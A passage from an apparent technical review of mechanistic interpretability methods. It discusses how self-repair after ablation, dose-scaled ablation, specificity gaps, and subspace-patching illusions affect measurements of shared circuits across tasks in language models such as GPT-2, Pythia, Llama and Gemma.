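They traced another part of the self-repair to a small number of MLP neurons. If a neuron normally subtracts 0.7 for every 1.0 that a head adds, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer repaired at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

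*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) separated the sources of self-repair on the IOI task by zero-ablating the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from heads that suppressed the name less after the ablation, and 0.14 from normalisation.

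The amount restored also depends on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits in total, compensation in Pythia-410M slightly exceeded the loss. In Pythia-12B, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. With a fixed minimum effect of 0.2 logits, this group of heads would count as unimportant in the small model and important in the large one. Compensation could therefore account for part of any difference in measured sharing between small and large models.

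### How compensation changes the overlap

Compensation can hide a head that two tasks share, and it can also make an unshared head look shared. In a hypothetical network, head $h$ contributes 2.0 logits to each of tasks A and B. When a researcher removes $h$, a later head $k$ restores 1.4 logits on task A but only 0.4 on task B, so the net loss is 0.6 on A and 1.6 on B. With a cutoff of 1.0, $h$ is included in B's circuit but not A's, although both tasks use it equally.

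The search then continues on task A with $h$ ablated. Before that ablation, removing $k$ would have lowered the score on A by 0.1 logits. Now it lowers the score by 1.5, so $k$ stays in A's circuit. If $k$ normally contributes 1.2 logits to task B, it is in B's circuit as well, and the two circuits share a head that A barely used before $h$ was ablated.

| Procedure | Circuit for A | Circuit for B | Shared head |
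|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions in the intact model | $h$ | $h, k$ | $h$ |
| Remove one head at a time | none | $h, k$ | none |
| Remove in sequence, $h$ first | $k$ | $h, k$ | $k$ |

The Jaccard overlap is 1/2 in both the first and last rows, even though the shared head has changed. If a third task used $k$ but not $h$, its overlap with A would rise from 0 to 1.

The order of testing matters here, as it does for OR gates. Because $k$ responds to $h$, it must come after $h$ in the model, so a search like ACDC, which starts at the output, would test $k$ first. Removing $k$ reduces performance by only 0.1, so the search deletes it. Removing $h$ then reduces performance by the full 2.0, so A's circuit correctly contains $h$.

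Self-repair may distort measurements of real circuits less than it does in this example. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. A very large effect cut by a third still exceeds the cutoff, so compensation mainly misplaces components near it. But the three name movers have the largest positive direct effects of any heads in the IOI circuit, and removing all of them reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. This suggests that compensation can hide even the most important heads on a narrow task.

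### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair mostly consists of responses that were already active before the ablation. Earlier experiments compared a component at its normal value with the same component ablated. Two values aren't enough to tell whether a later component switches on after the ablation or always responds in proportion to the earlier component's value.

To get more points, they used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose that a neuron important for the answer outputs $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Any replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

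$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner prompt. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint $m$ of those two values, so it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. For example, if a neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version, then $m=4$.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
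|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Mean of a reference set | 4.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Resample, another true statement | 5.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Resample, the false partner | 3 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation reverses this neuron's signal at four times its normal strength on the true statement and strengthens it fourfold on the false one, instead of removing it. Mean ablation nearly removes it, at least for this pair. When a neuron's two values are nearly equal, even a small error in the mean produces a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of other prompts gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on which prompt the researcher draws.

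They then measured how later components responded. For each later component $r$, they replaced its activation with the value from the partner prompt and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They did this at several doses and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$ responds to the neuron's signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part of $r$'s effect that doesn't depend on that signal. A component with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the signal, while one with a positive slope, a relay, passes it on.

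For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, $\text{own}_r$ is about −1.79 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.16. Its effect is therefore −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the signal removed, and −0.63 with the signal reversed. (The −5.7 given for this neuron in an earlier section combines true and false statements.) The neuron works against the right answer at every dose in this range. Removing the signal weakens this effect by 1.16, which an ablation study would count as compensation.

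Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, in four models from different families. They report that 68 follow the law, meaning that the slope was reliably different from zero, and that 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the effects at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the effects at +½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. Drawing a straight line between the measured points on either side of each half dose predicted them better. The responses are therefore gradual, which counts against a switch, but not exactly linear.

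The main experiments cover one task, judging statements true or false, and test individual directions that the researchers selected because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The split of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components.

They repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the source of the signal. Seven of ten later heads from the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded.

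The IOI result is weaker evidence about backups than it seems. A neuron's activation is one number, so every replacement value falls on the dose scale, but a head's output is a vector, and a vector of zeros may not lie on the line between the head's output for "Mary" and its output for "John". Moving along that line changes which name heads 9.6 and 9.9 promote, but they still promote names. The third name mover, 10.0, also remains active. A backup that responds only when the name movers stop promoting any name would therefore not respond in this experiment. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 might be backups of that kind, since both behave much like name movers. Ahmad and colleagues say that they can't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

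### Is measured sharing an illusion?

If compensation is common, an overlap between two circuits might say little about the intact model. The argument has four premises.

1. Researchers include a component in a circuit because ablating it changes the output.
2. Ablating one component changes the effects of others, so the measurements describe a damaged network.
3. The amount of compensation differs between tasks, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.
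4. Components that compensate on one task are ordinary working parts on another.

The conclusion is that an overlap shows how the network reacts to damage, and not what the tasks share.

The first premise is true of activation patching and of searches like ACDC, but only partly true of gradient scores, which estimate effects without removing anything. A gradient does reflect components that are already counteracting a head. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1.0 that a head adds, the head's gradient is 0.3, so a gradient method can also miss a shared head. Gradient methods are much less likely to include a dormant backup by mistake. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

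The second premise has good evidence from several models and kinds of component, but the third has much less support. Repair varies between tokens and between models, so it probably varies between tasks too, but none of these studies measured how much it changes the overlap between two tasks' circuits. If later components restored the same share of $h$'s contribution on both tasks, $h$ would probably be in both circuits or neither.

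In support of the fourth premise, Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. It is therefore realistic for a head like $k$ to be dormant on one task and active on another. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same later heads compensate in many different contexts. If they do, those heads could be included in the circuits for many tasks and raise the overlap between unrelated ones.

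Ahmad and colleagues' account gives a reason to doubt the step from the second premise to the conclusion. In the invented example, $k$ contributes 0.1 to task A normally and 1.5 when $h$ is gone. A line through those two points has $\text{own}_k = 1.5$ and $\gamma_k = -1.4$. On this reading, $h$ already suppresses $k$ through a connection in the intact network, and ablation only reveals that connection. Halving the signal from $h$ would test this. If $k$ responds proportionally, its contribution would rise to 0.8, but if it responds like a switch, its contribution might stay at 0.1.

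Some evidence from other studies favours a response that is already active before ablation. Gong and colleagues found that the eight IOI backups contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, about a third of the 1.68 they contributed after the name movers were removed. The backups' response also grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions on ordinary text in five of seven model families. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backups in the IOI circuit.

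An experiment by Gupta and colleagues makes a simple direct connection between retrieval heads and backup heads less likely. In Pythia-410M, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected backup heads. The backup heads' contribution barely changed, whereas it had risen when they ablated the retrieval heads completely. If these backup heads have a standing response to the retrieval heads, the signal must reach them mostly through other components.

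Even if every backup has a standing response, removing $h$ still lowers the output by 0.6 on one task and 1.6 on the other, and a fixed cutoff still puts $h$ in only one circuit. The standing response does change how to interpret the 0.6. If $k$ subtracts 1.4 whenever $h$ is present, then 0.6 is the correct net effect of $h$ in the intact model. Removing $k$ would raise the output by 1.4, so a search that ignores the sign of effects would find $k$ without ablating $h$ first. If $k$ is instead nearly dormant while $h$ is present, as in the original example, the search finds $k$ only after removing $h$.

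So compensation, whatever its cause, can make an ablation-based overlap either too low or too high. The claim that ablation creates the shared components is much weaker. It is false for components that already respond in the intact model, and unresolved for heads such as 10.1 and 10.6. Nobody has shown that compensation moves enough components across the cutoff, on enough pairs of tasks, to account for published overlaps, so the evidence doesn't support calling measured sharing in general an illusion.

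### Measuring sharing despite compensation

Researchers can report direct effects along with ablation results. In the invented example, this shows that $h$ contributes 2.0 to both tasks. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues designed it, similarly measures a head's direct influence on the output while holding all other heads at their normal outputs, so they can't compensate. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare IOI with Colored Objects, so backup heads probably affected their 78 per cent overlap less than they would have in an ordinary ablation study. The method is less effective at preventing compensation for earlier heads, such as inhibition heads, because it lets later heads respond once the change has reached its target. Measuring direct effects also misses any component that influences the answer only through others.

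Ablating components jointly can reveal backups that single ablations miss. On task A, removing $h$ lowers performance by 0.6 and removing $k$ lowers it by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 2.1, three times the sum. Gong and colleagues found that removing the IOI name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Joint tests quickly require a lot of compute, though. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

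Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a known group of important components, the primary set. They measure how much each other head matters with the primary set in place, remove the set, and measure again. Heads are ranked by the increase:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the primary set removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with it intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when the researcher removes head $u$. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The method needs only two ablation runs per candidate head, plus two reference runs.

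With the three name movers as the primary set, the ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Even so, about eight of the 133 other heads still ranked above the average backup. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

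They then tested whether the eight highest-ranked heads were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they held these eight at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads, although the random result varied a lot. The top eight apparently include heads that help compensate but aren't on the original list. However, the two sets are not interchangeable, because removing the top eight along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the documented backups. That was only slightly closer than the result for random heads, which was 1.24 away.

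The method is less convincing beyond the IOI backups. In twelve tests covering four kinds of attention head, the ranking agreed with measured repair eleven times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also have to know the primary set already, and a set chosen by ablating heads one at a time may leave out heads whose importance is hidden because other components compensate for their loss.

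A second way to look for backups is to remove a circuit and run the search again. Punzo and colleagues did this for their animacy circuits in four models. They deleted the edges of a circuit with at least 85 per cent faithfulness, ran EAP-IG on what remained, and found almost no faithful replacement in any model. Removing only the most necessary part of the circuit gave the same result.

This is evidence against a compact, independent backup, but a backup could still depend on parts of the original circuit. The IOI backups probably rely on the inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid. Deleting the whole IOI circuit would also remove those heads and leave the backups with little of that information. Removing one stage at a time, such as only the name movers, is a better test for such backups. Punzo and colleagues also note that a backup might be too spread out for their method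 to find.

Compensation can be important even when the total response is small. In Pythia-12B, the changes in other heads' contributions after an ablation added up to only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, the damage rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Some heads evidently changed by much more than you would expect from the total, perhaps because other changes cancelled theirs out. Any of these heads could cross a cutoff.

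Adding backups to a circuit makes it more complete, but treating them like any other component would reintroduce apparent sharing. Researchers could label each component as primary or backup on each task and report the overlaps separately. For tasks A and B, $h$ would be primary on both, while $k$ would be a backup on A and primary on B.

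## Damage to several tasks as a test of sharing

Researchers can test whether one task depends on another task's circuit, instead of counting the units the two circuits have in common. They can ablate task B's circuit and check whether performance on task A drops. They can also ablate everything except B's circuit and check whether the model can still perform A.

The table shows the expected results of these tests in a hypothetical network, where task C is unrelated to A or B. Only the second row includes units that every task needs.

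| What A and B have in common | A with B's circuit removed | C with B's circuit removed | A with only B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | works | works | fails |
| Units that every task needs | fails | fails | fails |
| One step, followed by separate steps | fails | works | fails |
| B's circuit contains all of A's | fails | works | works |

When removing B's circuit makes A fail, the failure is evidence of a connection between A and B only if C still works. Running B's circuit alone is a stricter test, and it misses the shared step in the third row. A small drop in performance after a removal doesn't prove that the tasks are independent, because self-repair can hide part of the damage.

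### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani turn the removal test into a number. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy, in percentage points, that task A loses when the researcher ablates task B's circuit, and let $T$ be the set of tasks. The specificity gap for A is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If A loses 60 points without its own circuit and 10 points without any of five others, its gap is 50.

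Because the gap uses an average over the other tasks, it doesn't measure sharing between a particular pair. Suppose one of the five other tasks uses the same mechanism as A, so removing its circuit also lowers performance on A by 60 points. The average drop over the five rises from 10 to 20, and the gap falls only from 50 to 40. A researcher has to look at the separate drops to find the related pair.

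A gap near zero is ambiguous too. The circuits may contain the same units, or removing any one circuit may damage the model so badly that accuracy on A cannot fall further. Removing any circuit, including A's own, may also leave accuracy on A intact.

Removing any large set of units does some harm, so Li and Subramani also ablate a control: a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of units of each type. They report the extra damage from the circuit as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

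$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the control set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For some circuits no such control exists. At the 10 per cent cutoff, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control. Any control must therefore have fewer blocks than the circuit. Ablating it will probably do less damage for that reason alone, which makes the circuit look more important than it is.

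### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani ablated the circuits for their six tasks in five models and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. They selected the circuits using the 10 per cent cutoff and a 50 per cent consensus rule. The last column shows the extra damage compared with the control.

| Circuits | Gap under zero ablation | Gap under mean ablation | Extra damage, zero ablation |
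|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 56% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 11% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 49% |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 50% |

Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit of whole components does a lot of damage to that task, but removing another task's circuit does about as much. This is unsurprising because the circuits overlap heavily. In the Gemma 2 models, the Boolean logic and IOI circuits are identical, so removing one is the same experiment as removing the other.

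The RelP gap averages 5.4 points, but it is 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma 2 models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. RelP's component circuits also do only slightly more damage than random sets, so there was less task-specific damage to find.

The neuron circuits look much more specific, but they differ greatly in size, and the gap doesn't correct for that. A task with a large circuit could have a positive gap just because removing more neurons does more harm. Size can't be the whole explanation in Gemma 2 2B, though. The circuit for the hard ARC questions has only 173 neurons, while the other five average about 2,600, yet removing it did roughly twice as much damage to accuracy on those questions as removing another task's circuit. The two ARC tasks and CopyColors lost between 55 and 72 per cent of their accuracy when their own circuits were removed, compared with 26 to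 31 per cent when another task's circuit was removed.

Specificity, like overlap, depends on the cutoff. When the circuits keep the top 30 per cent of neurons for each example instead of the top 10 per cent, the gap falls to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

IOI is an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing the IOI circuit doesn't change accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani's results from similar tests in Gemma 2 2B suggest why. These tests used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with a tenth as many units. Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts left the model with perfect accuracy on IOI. But removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features cut the probability of the right name by a factor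 of at least 160,000.

They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. If so, removing the consensus circuit leaves the name-selecting features in place, and the zero gap for IOI does not show whether those features are shared.

### Removing only the shared part

Removing a whole circuit may not reveal the effect of its task-specific parts if the circuit also contains a general-purpose core. If removing the core alone brings accuracy on task A to zero, removing any circuit that contains the core will do the same, whatever else is in it. Li and Subramani therefore split each pair of component circuits into the shared part and the two exclusive parts, and removed each part separately. For this test they used stricter circuits, containing only components that recur in every example.

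Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive part mostly harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, removing the exclusive part affected the task little more than removing a random set of components did. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant components that can't do the task without the shared part.

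Ablating the exclusive part of addition's circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 95 per cent and on the other tasks by 25 per cent on average. This is good evidence of a mechanism that matters much more for addition than for the other tasks. Neither the overlap nor the gap for whole circuits reveals this mechanism. At the 10 per cent cutoff, addition's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has a Jaccard overlap of about 0.74 with the other tasks' circuits, and its EAP-IG circuits aren't noticeably more specific than theirs.

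If removing the core damages two tasks, both need its components, but they may need them for different reasons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components are common to all six tasks, and 14 of these are MLP blocks. Random circuits with the same numbers of blocks would have only about three in common. But each block contains 8,192 neurons, and two tasks could rely on different ones. The small overlap between neuron circuits suggests that tasks often use different neurons within the same block.

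One of the three shared heads, head 18 in layer 15, is a clearer example of general-purpose work. It puts 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent on the names in IOI. Removing it could harm both tasks because both require fetching words from the prompt, though they use those words very differently.

### Damage from unfamiliar activations

Removal can also harm a task that doesn't use the removed information. Suppose a component's output ranges from 9 to 11 across prompts, and only task A uses the variation. Setting the output to 0, far outside its normal range, may break every task, but setting it to 10 harms only A. With zero ablation, a researcher could conclude that task B shares a computation with A when B only needs the output to stay in its normal range.

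The random control gives a rough idea of the size of this general damage. Li and Subramani tested CopyColors at two late points in the training of OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components. At the 10 per cent cutoff, removing a random set did as much damage as removing the circuit. At the 30 per cent cutoff, accuracy fell from 93–98 per cent to 28–30 per cent without the circuit and to 38–63 per cent without a random set. Guessing among four answers would give 25 per cent, so much of the damage did not depend on which components were removed. Even a matched control may underestimate the general damage if circuits tend to include the components with the largest outputs.

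To check whether their results depend on zero ablation, Li and Subramani repeated the removals with mean ablation. They replaced each activation with its average over the target task's corrupted prompts, computed separately for each token position. Across 180 combinations of model, task and removed circuit, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for component circuits with either attribution method. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with one attribution method and 0.80 with the other.

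In the example above, switching to the mean would have eliminated the damage to B. The high correlation and the similar gaps are therefore evidence that most of the cross-task damage doesn't come from zeros alone. Unfamiliar activations could still contribute, because setting dozens of components to their averages at once can also create a combination that no prompt produces.

This check changed only how they tested the finished circuits. They found the circuits once, with EAP-IG and RelP, and used the same circuits in the zero and mean tests, so the overlap between them could not have changed. The 0.97 therefore doesn't show that overlap is independent of the ablation method. Testing that requires searching for the circuits again with each method. When Mondorf and colleagues did this for their string-editing tasks, the zero and mean circuits contained notably different activations.

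### Running the copy circuit on other tasks

Mondorf and colleagues also ran each circuit alone on the other tasks. They scored faithfulness by comparing the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's. A score of 1 means the two are identical. All six circuits for single-string operations scored above 0.94 on their own tasks.

The copy circuit's faithfulness on swapping is 0.64 over all tokens but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two tasks differ. A circuit that copied perfectly and never swapped would also score about 0.64 on strings of four or five symbols when the end marker is scored too, so the 0.64 is not evidence that the copy circuit can swap.

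The 0.01 may partly reflect the values used outside the copy circuit. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the circuit on swap prompts, they kept everything outside it at the average values from copy prompts. Those averages may include a constant signal that the operation is copying, like the component $t$ in the earlier example. Running the circuit again with averages from swap prompts would show whether the failure comes from the circuit itself or from those values. Mondorf and colleagues note that what a circuit leaves out helps determine its behaviour.

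A circuit's success on another task is more informative than its failure. The repeat circuit reaches 90 per cent accuracy on copying, so it contains enough for most copying. This result and the copy circuit's high containment in the other circuits are two separate reasons to think that repeating uses the same parts as copying. The circuit for prepending one string to another does well on all four two-string tasks, but it is the largest of the ten, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain what another task needs.

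Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit alone can do the echo task, which outputs a string with its last symbol doubled, but their union gets 78 per cent of echo problems right. This suggests that the two circuits contain parts that can work together. Adding an equal number of random activations to the repeat circuit instead would show how much of the gain requires the reverse circuit.

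### A circuit found from mixed prompts

A single circuit can work on two tasks without the tasks sharing a mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small with IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names. For each of three sets of prompts, they scored edges by ablating them one at a time and kept the top 5 per cent.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
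|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| Half of each | 0.84 | 0.46 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, and the sequence circuit does worse on IOI than a run on the corrupted prompts would. The mixed circuit handles both tasks, so a researcher who saw only its scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

The edges suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a limit of 5 per cent, or about 1,600 edges, leaves room for most of what each task needs. The mixed circuit shares 31 per cent of its edges with only the IOI circuit, 38 per cent with only the sequence circuit, and 26 per cent with both. The three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one leaves out over 40 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges, yet it does IOI equally well. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller circuits would be a stricter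 test, because two separate mechanisms should eventually stop fitting in one circuit.

The same figures show that two circuits can be related even though neither can do the other's task. The single-task circuits must share at least the 26 per cent of edges that the mixed circuit took from both, so their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.15, compared with about 0.03 by chance.

Mixing prompts from two tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit selected using EAP scores from equal numbers of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding.

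### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

Some researchers test for sharing with a smaller intervention than removing a component. They look for a direction in a component's activations that represents some variable, and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $z$ and $z'$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

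$$z+\big(v^\top z'-v^\top z\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A direction that changes the answer on two tasks may therefore not be strong evidence that both use the same variable.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. It outputs the third value plus twice the second, so the output is always $x$. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

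Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to $2\times2+1=5$. The output changes because the difference in the first value pushes the second to 2, a value that no input produces. Patching either value alone would leave the output unchanged. Someone who saw only the patched output could wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores its input.

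They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that marks which name came first. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which contributes little to the IOI circuit, and separately searched the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name ended up with the higher logit.

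| Patch | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later computation" means the queries of the three name movers. All three patches have a similar effect in the residual stream. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole block makes the model slightly better at choosing the right name.

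Makelov and colleagues expect directions like this in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal. If they are right, a researcher who searched the same layer on two tasks could find a working direction for each and report a shared site that neither task normally uses. Resampling the whole block avoids this problem because the block really produces the new value. Patching only some of a block's neurons may not avoid it, because if two neurons normally cancel each other out, changing only one has an effect that the pair never has.

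### The dispute over the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information.

They first apply the test to the toy network's third value, which does carry the signal. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along what remains moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify a real pathway as an illusion.

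This result holds only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. The patch that Makelov and colleagues define uses a vector of length one, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length gives an output of 5, so the real direction passes. The false direction also passes, because the network has only one output number and removing the ignored part therefore leaves both directions pointing the same way. So we can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works.

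Wu and colleagues also argue more generally, without relying on this calculation, that activations often vary in ways that don't affect later layers, and that a real representation can include some of that variation. A direction that loses much of its effect in the test is therefore suspicious but not necessarily false.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Although the logit difference fell by 46.7 per cent, the answer changed on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Both measures are reasonable, but they capture different effects, so a comparison between tasks should use the same one for both.

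In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the answer from the other prompt. This objection also applies to claims about sharing, so a direction learned on one task and then tested, without further training, on new prompts from another is much better evidence of sharing than two directions trained separately.

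The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and changed the answer on about 70 per cent of prompts through the residual stream, but on only 4 per cent through the MLP block. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name position. Before treating a direction in that block as shared between two tasks, a researcher should patch the whole block on each task and check that the answer changes.
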